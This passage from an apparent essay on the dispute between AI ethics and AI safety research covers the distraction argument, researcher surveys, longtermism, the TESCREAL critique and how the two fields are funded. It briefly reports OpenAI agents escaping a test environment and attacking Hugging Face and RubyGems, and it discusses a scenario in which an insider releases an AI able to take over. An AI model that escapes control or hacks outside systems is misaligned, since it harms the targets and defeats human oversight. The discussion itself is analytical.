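The Undark piece gives a more modest account of the motive, which is that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than fixing the harms its products are already doing. Campaigning against extinction in 2040, for example, does not require a company to pay its data labellers more this year. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender makes a related complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where journalists defer to people from the industry, whether they are enthusiastic or frightened. The article adds that critics either go unheard or end up in a "sceptics box".

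The safety side can point out that the warnings predate commercial chatbots. Bostrom wrote about badly programmed superintelligence in 2002. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It is hard to see either of them as part of a sales campaign. This doesn't fully answer the critics, because even a sincere warning can help a company market its products.

But a claim that suits a company may also be true, and it can be checked against evidence from outside the company. Hugging Face provided some when it reported the attack to the FBI, before anybody knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Outside researchers uncovered the raid on RubyGems. The agents had escaped by exploiting weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had missed. These events don't demonstrate superintelligence, but they show that at least some of the alarming claims about hacking ability were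 more than hype.

The charge of regulatory capture could be right even if the warnings are accurate, because companies can ask for rules that suit them whether or not they exaggerate the danger. Many safety advocates want binding regulation, so they have a reason to join Gebru in opposing self-regulation, though they would still disagree with her about what the rules are for.

Gebru's public position had not softened by the end of 2026. Duran (2026) introduced a November interview with her, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the "apocalyptic storyline" was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports a later CNN interview in which she argued that talk of future autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination and opaque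 decisions. This repeats the distraction argument, the objection for which there is some data.

### Testing the distraction argument

The argument that existential risk distracts from present harms assumes that both draw on the same limited supply of attention, money and talent. If so, more for one means less for the other. Whether that is bad depends on which risks are more serious, so the argument cannot settle the dispute by itself. Someone who thought extinction likely would want some resources to move from present harms to existential risk.

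Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening paragraphs, one group about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias, and the third about the benefits of AI. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

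Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter. If the distraction argument is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how far their ratings differed from the control group's. The last column gives the P value, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a result is significant if this value is below 0.05.

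| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

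Six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction from the one the distraction argument predicts, although only one of those six is statistically significant. The exception is the impact rating in May, where the existential headlines lowered concern by 0.42 points. That result narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge the mixed results and fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. The title of their paper makes a stronger claim. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

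Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. Participants could give both kinds of risk a high rating, whereas in the news the two compete for limited attention and front-page space.

Search data from 2023 are closer to the real situation but harder to interpret. People mostly searched Google for leading ethics researchers and organisations at least as often after that spring's warnings about existential risk as before. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, the estimated effect of interest in existential risk was close to zero for most ethics topics, with a moderate fall for copyright and a moderate rise for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. These estimates depend on the assumption that no unmeasured event affected several topics at once, which is unlikely to hold in a year when new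 AI products were constantly in the news.

Policy makers also continued to address present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four round tables on risks were about subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international processes and national policies were better places to deal with bias and misinformation. An ethics researcher might well see that as evidence that existential risk distracts from present harms.

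A survey of 82 people found that those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about bias, with a correlation of 0.28. With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. People who had first answered questions about safety were no less willing to support funding for research on bias, and they gave more support to policies against it. These results are useful but tentative evidence, and they concern only attitudes.

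None of this settles how grants or jobs are divided, because that depends on budgets as well as concern. Suppose a foundation funds ten fellowships, all in fairness research. After a year of headlines about extinction, its trustees worry more about both kinds of risk and split the fellowships equally between fairness and safety research. Every trustee would tell a survey that bias matters more to them than before, but fairness research would have lost half its fellowships. Now suppose that a donor who used to fund pandemic research pays for ten new safety fellowships instead. Fairness research loses nothing, however little the donor cares about it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the safety money would otherwise have funded, which no survey of the public can show.

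Even when the two sides' concerns are compatible, the policies they favor can conflict. Restricting the most advanced AI to a few licensed companies might slow a dangerous race, but it would also concentrate power, which was one of the harms DAIR listed.

The distraction argument is simpler for a researcher considering a move from fairness research to AI safety, because the resource being diverted is her own labour. If she believes her work does more good in fairness research, Hoes and Gilardi's results on whether newspaper readers can worry about two issues at once give her no reason to change her mind.

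### What AI researchers say they fear

Both sides claim support from AI researchers in general, and each can cite a large survey. *What are AI researchers worried about* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3.4% of researchers named existential risk when asked for their single biggest worry about AI. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to its *FAQ*, the median researcher in its 2023 survey put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5% or more.

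In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers since 2020 to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 completed responses. They asked an open question about respondents' worries and sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). One respondent whose answer was categorised as malicious use worried about people deploying "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit, not about a rogue superintelligence.

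The 3.4% figure depends heavily on how the categories were chosen. The team had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). It put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable under disempowerment, although most safety researchers would call that existential risk. Together the five categories come to 12.0%, more than any single category in the list. The team allowed an answer to count in several categories, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

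In the same table, bias, the central subject of fairness research, was the main worry in only 4.5% of answers, and privacy in 4.0%. If 3.4% makes existential risk a fringe concern, then bias is nearly as fringe. A fairer reading is that researchers worry about many different things, so any narrow category will look small.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, the survey team's own account, answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". That conclusion goes too far, because the survey asked for people's greatest worry, and someone whose greatest worry is unemployment may also be concerned about extinction.

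This is also why the two surveys differ so much. Suppose every AI researcher thought there was a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and was almost certain that it would flood the next election with false stories. Asked what worried them most, they would all say misinformation, so existential risk would get 0% in that survey. The survey that asked for the probability of extinction would get a median of 5%.

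Critics of AI Impacts say its survey questions suggest the idea of existential risk to respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them take an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk, that several differently worded questions produced medians of 5% or 10%, and that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. The last point addresses the suspicion that committed safety researchers had swamped the survey, but people who have barely thought about a subject may write "5%" simply because it is a small round number. AI Impacts itself treats the figures as rough estimates, not reliable forecasts.

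Most of the people invited to each survey did not respond. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey, and the answers they analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations. Both surveys also took place well before the incidents of 2026, so they can't show whether the break-ins changed anyone's mind.

A third approach is to have experts choose from a list of risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. The top four were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Researchers from either field could find their own concerns among them.

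Beliefs about the future of AI seem to matter more than any of these rankings. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who considered human-level general AI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Much of the dispute is about what AI will be able to do, though part of it is about what to value.

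### Harms that accumulate

Some researchers have tried to show that the two sides are worried about stages of the same process. The fullest attempt is Atoosa Kasirzadeh's philosophy paper *Two types of AI existential risk*. She calls the usual scenario "decisive", because a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends or cripples civilisation. An "accumulative" catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, each of which weakens society's ability to cope with the next, until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

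For example, suppose that synthetic media leave people unable to agree on basic facts, automation ruins the finances of several states, and AI-assisted hacking makes banks and hospitals unreliable. Each would be bad but survivable on its own. If a pandemic arrived after all three, governments might be unable to persuade, pay or treat people, even if no AI system involved were superintelligent or had goals of its own.

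This fits Bostrom's original definition, which doesn't require the damage to be sudden. The idea also had some support among the 2023 critics. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that a researcher cited in the pause letter said AI could worsen existential threats without reaching human-level intelligence.

The idea of accumulative risk is a good answer to the objection about responsibility, since a company or a government is behind every harm along the way. It also doesn't require praising the products. It is a weaker answer to the objection about evidence, because the separate harms are documented but the last step is speculative. Nobody has shown that the harms add up to an irreversible collapse, and societies have recovered from wars and depressions that did far more damage than AI has done so far.

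Some ethics researchers may not want the importance of their work to depend on a theory about extinction. If an error in a risk model leads investigators to wrongly target a family, that is an injustice whether or not it makes the collapse of civilisation more likely.

The idea could make switching fields easier because it gives researchers from the two fields a reason to talk to each other. But it also implies that someone who reduces discrimination or disinformation is already working against existential risk, and a researcher who accepts this has less reason to change her research problem.

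### From the argument to a career

Much AI safety work does not require people to accept the existential-risk framing, so rejecting that framing is not a reason to avoid the work. Silva and Oduro found that many safety abstracts don't mention any harm, let alone extinction. A researcher can study how agents break out of a test environment because she fears for humanity or because she agrees with Gebru that companies should not release defective products, and the experiments would be much the same.

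People could sign the pause letter without believing that AI would cause extinction. The signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023) had concerns ranging from existing AI to the far future, and nearly all were alarmed by how little anyone understood the systems. Many ethics researchers raise a similar concern about opaque algorithms. However, the interviewees had all chosen to sign, so their answers can't show how someone who found the letter offensive would feel about working with signatories.

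The objections also differ in how much they should matter to an individual researcher. Doubts about the evidence would put her off projects on extinction, but not off a study of unauthorised hacking. If she thinks that talk of rogue machines protects companies, she could write about the same failures and attribute them to the company. The charge of advertising is harder to address. If she believes that any paper on dangerous capabilities, even a careful one, helps a company sell its product as powerful, her own opinion of the extinction scenarios makes no difference. The distraction argument concerns the work she would leave behind, so it gives her a reason to stay in her field even if every safety researcher she meets agrees with her about Gebru.

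Whether employers insist on the existential-risk framing also matters. A university department might care only about a researcher's methods, while a fellowship programme might ask applicants to explain how their project reduces existential risk. An applicant could honestly describe a smaller harm, but might lose the place to somebody who gave the expected answer.

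## Objections to longtermist influence

Häggström notes that many AI safety researchers have a background in effective altruism and longtermism, so an AI ethics researcher may object to their moral theory before looking at any safety problems. Critics argue that longtermist values are wrong, that the ideas behind them descend from eugenics, and that a small, like-minded group decides what the field works on. They support these objections with arguments, documents and counts of papers. The claim that these objections keep people out of AI safety is an inference.

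### The longtermist argument

The case for longtermism has three premises:

- People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive today.
- There may be a very large number of them.
- People today can affect whether they live, and how well.

If all three are true, much of the value of anything people do now lies in its effect on later generations. Extinction would prevent those generations from existing, so reducing the risk of it becomes a central priority.

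The argument becomes a ranking of causes when combined with effective altruism's aim of doing the most good with limited resources, because that aim requires comparing very different benefits on one scale. The usual scale is expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability.

For example, a donor might choose between funding two programmes. One corrects a hospital algorithm that refers too few Black patients for treatment, and is certain to save 10,000 lives. The other lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If 10 trillion people could live in the future, the second programme saves 10 million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the first. Even if the donor has overestimated its effect on extinction a hundredfold, the second programme still saves ten times as many lives in expectation.

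These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction. The premises also don't lead to this choice unless the donor accepts that the highest expected value should decide it even when the probability is tiny, and that nothing she owes to people alive now overrides that. Many people who agree that future generations matter would reject one or both of these assumptions.

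### Why the ranking offends

Someone who works on discrimination will notice that the hospital programme lost even though its benefit to real patients was certain. It would have lost even if it had saved a million lives, and better evidence about present harm can't reverse the result, because the assumed number of future people is so much larger than the number alive today. The calculation also counts deaths but gives no weight to the fact that the hospital wronged these patients and owes them a remedy.

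People in AI safety have sometimes bluntly ranked extinction above other harms. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro quote him in their paper on anti-Black harm and object that a problem affecting one group can never count as existential in such a calculation, however severe it is for that group. Their conclusion follows from Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which requires a global threat.

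Silva and Oduro base their objection on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all of humanity. Researchers who promise to save "humanity" may then have his safety in mind without saying so. In Silva and Oduro's data, only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. They conclude that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The counts can't show this, because nobody measured severity. The study also defines its categories so that most work on bias in language models counts as ethics, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge.

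Another objection is that longtermist ethics "justify present-day sacrifices in the name of a supposedly greater tomorrow", as *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) puts it. One of the paper's examples is the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. He fits the objection badly because he was counting deaths from car crashes and pandemics, which threaten people now alive. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a charge of elitism, according to which powerful people dwell on extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

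Longtermists can answer that their first premise gives every person equal weight, and that ranking a problem second is different from dismissing it. Geoffrey Hinton's best-known remark on the subject shows the difference. Silva and Oduro quote him as saying that machines replacing humanity would be "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Häggström gives the rest of the sentence, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He had already accused Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres of maliciously leaving out the same words in 2024. He is guessing at their motive, but the missing words matter because they show that Hinton ranks the two problems while also saying that both need work now.

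### Safety work without longtermism

Extinction would kill everyone alive, which is reason enough to prevent it. Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument is valid, but has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public. He finds it "unnecessarily roundabout" to talk about people thousands or millions of years away when readers and their families could die within years, and thinks it may even suggest that the matter isn't urgent. He notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley take a similar view in a 2023 paper, subtitled "Longtermism's limited role", on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes.

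Worry about the dangers of AI is also older than longtermism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a catastrophe in which machines come to dominate people. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, published his book on longtermism more than sixty years later.

Leaving out future people does change the donor's decision. The table shows the same calculation for three sizes of effect, using today's population of about 8 billion. The hospital programme still saves 10,000 lives.

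| Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives saved, counting 10 trillion future people | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100,000 | 80 |

The extinction programme is the better choice in every row if future people are counted. If they are not, it is much better in the first row, slightly worse in the second and hardly worth considering in the third. The donor then needs evidence about how likely the danger is and how much the programme would reduce it. She also needs to know when the catastrophe might happen, because one in 2150 would harm almost nobody alive today.

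A fairness researcher can therefore reject longtermism and still have a good reason to work on AI safety, as long as she thinks the risk is fairly high and fairly near. She does not have to agree that her old work was a poor use of her time.

### The TESCREAL critique

A 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres in the journal *First Monday* traced the goal of building artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies they call "TESCREAL", which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements hope that technology will remake humanity or carry it into space. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the pair coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics.

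Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind the goal of building general intelligence come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They also claim that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people pursuing this goal, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. In their view, these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to work instead on systems with defined tasks, for which it is possible to develop safety protocols.

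One reply is that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. For example, Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", and his follower Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation and regression, which fairness researchers now use to detect discrimination.

This answers the argument from ancestry but not the claim about attitudes today, which needs its own evidence, such as surveys or records of how people in the field hire and treat colleagues. Silva and Oduro think the absence of race from safety papers supports the claim of a eugenic lineage. That absence is weak evidence, because a team studying how a model does arithmetic has no reason to mention race, whatever its members believe.

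An argument's origins can still be a good reason to check it for a particular inherited mistake. Silva and Oduro say that the TESCREAL ideologies rely on a eugenicist conception of IQ. This would be a serious weakness in the case for AI risk if that case required ranking people and machines on a single scale of intelligence, but Häggström's version doesn't. He considers only the abilities relevant to taking control from people, and notes that GPT-4 was smarter than him in some respects and less smart in others.

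It is also unclear how far the critique applies to safety researchers. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, describes the paper as explaining how general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. Globaia, which published a guide to the paper, cautions that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all of their views and that many people working on AI are unaware of any connection to them. A researcher who wants companies to stop building generally intelligent systems would seem to agree with Gebru.

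Torres disagrees, arguing in Häggström's account that the common roots mean nobody should trust even those safety advocates who call for a slowdown, because they will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think alignment is solved. Häggström calls much of the critique "grievance archaeology", but he concedes that some of the evidence supports Torres. The heads of the three leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction and kept racing. Until about 2022, safety researchers mostly avoided talk of slowing AI down, for fear of looking like Luddites. This conduct would be just as troubling if the movement had no connection with eugenics.

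### Who sets the agenda

A researcher might accept longtermist ethics and still object that too few people decide what AI safety is about. The main study of how the community works is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published in *First Monday* in 2024. They call the people around effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography. Ahmed and colleagues analysed four channels through which the community develops and spreads its ideas:

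- **Career advice and online forums.** They ask the reader to imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates about doing the most good and takes a job building language models.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when AI will reach particular abilities and what might follow.
- **Research papers.** The imagined student, now at a company, reads safety papers that other members have posted to the same forums.
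- **Prize competitions.** Organisers offer money for work on questions they have chosen.

The channels reinforce each other. A forecast that advanced AI is near can persuade a student to change careers, and her first paper may answer a question that a prize committee set. Donors from effective altruism, including the foundation of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for some of this growth. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre that hosted a talk on the research, says that members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and so continue to influence public debate.

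*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns of a monoculture, in which people who trust each other and share assumptions also share blind spots. It proposes that safety researchers document their work openly enough for outsiders to challenge it.

Most of this happens in any growing field. FAccT also began with workshops, and foundations and technology companies helped fund it. Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network offers some support for that claim, because safety researchers in it have closer ties to one another than ethics researchers do.

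Another reply is that many safety researchers are not effective altruists. Neither side offers a count, but the reply is probably right. Safety research at major conferences has grown so fast since 2020 that the movement is unlikely to have supplied most of the new authors. Still, a minority can set the research agenda. If five trustees choose the topics for a grant programme and 95 researchers apply, the trustees' views matter most even if no applicant shares them.

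The longtermist agenda does not seem to dominate conferences, where Silva and Oduro found hardly any papers on the topics closest to the extinction scenarios. The critics have a better case on company policy. The largest AI developers publish frameworks that list the model abilities that would require them to add safeguards. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks focus on the same risks, namely weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. The companies wrote the frameworks themselves, without consulting the public. A developer could reply that discrimination law already covers employers and lenders who use its models, but a small number of people still decided which failures would require a company to act.

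Some evidence also suggests that safety research has blind spots. Silva and Oduro list several papers which found that filters for toxic language, or alignment training itself, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These are failures of safety methods, but researchers framed and published all of these papers as ethics. Data labour is also neglected. Poorly paid workers are one of the two main subjects of research at Gebru's institute, according to TIME, but Silva and Oduro's list of safety topics, adapted from published research agendas, has no category for them.

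### An attack from within AI safety

In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies may be willing to risk the human species. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, whoever or whatever enjoys it. If machines can be happy, and computers could run far more happy machines than Earth could feed people, the best future by this standard might have few or no people. Gebru objects that longtermists care so much about extinction that they neglect people alive now. Hendrycks fears that some longtermists might not care enough about *human* extinction if something happy replaces humanity.

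Hendrycks imagines the public voting to limit the power of AI systems and keep people in charge. A utilitarian employee who thought the AI systems would govern better, and that the limits would deprive them of an enormous amount of well-being, might be tempted to release a system capable of taking over. He calls this an "insider threat". To show that the view has supporters, he quotes Matthew Adelstein, a philosopher who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs".

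Hendrycks's evidence that such views are common in the industry is thin. He cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AI would be morally superior. Häggström cites a 2023 Twitter post by Critch about the attitudes of AI professionals that begins "From my recollection", so the figure may come from memory rather than a survey. Hendrycks also lists personal connections. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the two most central effective altruist organisations, now works at Anthropic, once shared a house with its chief executive and is married to its president. These connections are good evidence that the group is close-knit, but they are little help in predicting what any member would do in a crisis. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

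His scenario also faces a practical objection. A system that escapes human control will pursue whatever goals its training happened to produce, and these may have nothing to do with well-being. A utilitarian who wanted a universe of happy machines would have to solve alignment first, and until then would have much the same reason as everyone else to keep people in control.

Hendrycks and Gebru nonetheless agree that a few people should not use a powerful technology to impose unusual moral views on everyone. Hendrycks, who takes extinction risk seriously, calls the prospect "profoundly undemocratic", so someone can make this objection without dismissing that risk.

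Ethics researchers may find his alternative no more attractive. He favours Eigenism, a theory that people should give more weight to the well-being of those they are more closely connected to, as parents do with their children. He says the theory matches common sense and leaves room for compassion towards strangers. But if staff on a child welfare hotline gave extra weight to families they felt connected to, a fairness researcher would report it as unequal treatment.

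### If the researcher accepts the risks

Rejecting longtermist values gives a researcher little reason to avoid AI safety if she believes that advanced AI could do severe harm soon, because she can do the work for the sake of people alive today. The objection still applies if her employer sets priorities by longtermist values, for instance by asking her to drop a study of biased safety filters because the bias affects too few people. She can find this out before accepting a job by asking what work the team has recently turned down.

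The ideas' origins in eugenics should not deter her either, since they don't affect whether an AI agent will escape from a test environment. The claim that discriminatory attitudes persist is different, because a Black researcher deciding whether to join a particular group would reasonably care about how its members treat people like her, and a correct technical argument about AI risk would not reassure her. She can't judge this for a given workplace from the published evidence, so she would have to ask people who have worked there.

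The objection about who sets the agenda is the strongest, because it becomes more serious if the risks are real. It then matters a great deal who decides which failures count, which safeguards are good enough and when a company has to stop. A researcher could share Hendrycks's fear of extinction and still refuse to work at a company where she thought a small circle made those decisions badly. She could also join and argue for different priorities, and her knowledge of audits and affected communities would be most useful where few colleagues have it. But joining would be worthwhile only if she had some say over her research problem, and that depends largely on who funds the work.

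## Separate funders

A university researcher usually needs outside funding to hire students, so she can change research problems only as fast as she can find funding for a new one. The biggest private funders of AI safety and of AI ethics are different organisations. The safety funders have far more money to give, but they offer little of it through calls that a fairness researcher could answer. Her existing grants may also commit her group to its current work for years.

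### From a call to a doctoral thesis

In 2021, a computer science professor studying why speech recognition works worse for some accents could have applied to Fairness in AI, a programme that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran with Amazon. The programme offered between $600,000 and $1 million for up to three years (NSF, 2021). Before hiring anyone, she would have had to set out her research questions, hypotheses and the measures she would use to test them, in up to 15 pages.

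She wins the grant in 2022 and hires two doctoral students to do the work. When the money runs out in 2025, the students are three years into doctorates that often take five or more. Their best chance of another grant is to propose more work on accents, because they can build on results they already have. A student may therefore still be writing about accents in 2027 because of a grant deadline in August 2021.

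The professor herself has more freedom, because she can start a safety project alongside the old one. But she can't simply move her students to it, and she would need NSF's approval to change the aims of the existing grant. Safety grants restrict people in the same way. These restrictions would slow movement between the fields even if the two communities got on well.

### Two programmes at one agency

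In 2023 NSF opened a second programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy, which advises it and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. The same NSF division helped run this programme and the earlier one with Amazon, and their planned budgets were about equal. According to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*, NSF and Amazon committed up to $10 million each over three years. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) gives a budget of $20 million over two years.

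| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Outside partner | Amazon | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| Calls | 2019, 2020 and 2021 | One call, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 |
| Planned total | Up to $20m | $20m |
| Size of each grant | $600,000 to $1m (2021 call) | Up to $800,000, or up to $1.5m for larger projects |
| Length | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 years, or 4 for larger projects |
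| Partner's part in the review | None | Could observe it and read proposals and unattributed reviews |
| What the partner received later | Reports and meetings if it wanted them, and a licence to use inventions | NSF's annual and final project reports |

In the fairness call, NSF sought work on transparency, accountability, "potential adverse biases" and related topics, to produce AI that people would readily accept. NSF mainly wanted computer science research and required the lead researcher to be an expert in that field, so a sociologist could join a project but not lead one.

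Someone who knew AI safety only from arguments about extinction might not recognise the field in the second call. NSF was worried about crashes, overconfident predictions and systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", a plainer description of the alignment problem. Its examples of high-stakes uses included health care and criminal justice, both areas fairness researchers already studied.

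The professor could have applied, but she would have had to change her research as well as how she described it. Suppose her speech recogniser gets 6% of words wrong for one accent and 3% for another. That is a fairness problem even if no single mistake is dangerous. NSF wanted evidence of how systems behave in rare and unfamiliar conditions, for example evidence that a recogniser used for emergency calls would signal when it could not understand the caller. It ruled out projects that improved safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy, so closing the gap between 6% and 3% would probably not have been enough.

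Neither Amazon nor Open Philanthropy chose the winners. NSF kept Amazon out of the review and gave it only summary figures about the proposals. Amazon then paid its share directly to the winners, under its own contracts or gifts, and could ask them for reports, calls and site visits. It also received a free licence to any inventions. Open Philanthropy could see more before the decision, including proposals that failed, but NSF's special conditions for the safety grants contain no similar licence. Researchers therefore had more reason to avoid the fairness programme if they feared that a company would profit from their work, and the safety programme if they did not want a private funder to read their unfunded ideas.

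The partners also paid different shares. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the safety programme, which would be a quarter of the total if it was Open Philanthropy's only grant to the programme. Amazon's share of the fairness funding could reach half. NSF's online list of fairness awards leaves out Amazon's part, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so comparisons of the two fields based on public award data will understate the fairness grants.

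The safety money did attract academics, but apparently from neighbouring fields other than AI ethics. ExecutiveGov reported that the first round paid $10.9 million to 11 projects, and those it described dealt with learning algorithms that respect safety limits and with controlling systems that learn by trial and error. Two of the 11 involved members of GRASP, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). Engineers who already prove that robots will not crash had to change their work less than researchers who measure bias would.

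Every winner had to acknowledge the partner in print. A paper on speech recognition might carry a line thanking Amazon or Open Philanthropy. A colleague who thinks Open Philanthropy's founders hold a dangerous ideology may read that line as a sign of allegiance, even though it doesn't show what the researchers believe. The acknowledgement also stays in the paper after the money runs out in three or four years.

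### Who gives what

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide by a smaller funder, puts Coefficient's 2025 total at $409 million. The higher figure is the total for two of Coefficient's public funds, which cover a somewhat different set of grants.

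The other safety funders in the guide are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, gave $10 million in 27 grants in 2025 and expected to double that in 2026. An earlier edition of the guide, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), describes Schmidt as focused on academic research, so it is the most natural fit of the three for a university group.

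These funding sources overlap. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, used to be the only donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, but Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research organisation. Someone who objects to Moskovitz's money would have to avoid a large part of the field.

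On the ethics side, ten of the older foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, jointly launched Humanity AI on 14 October 2025, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). They promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, which is about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

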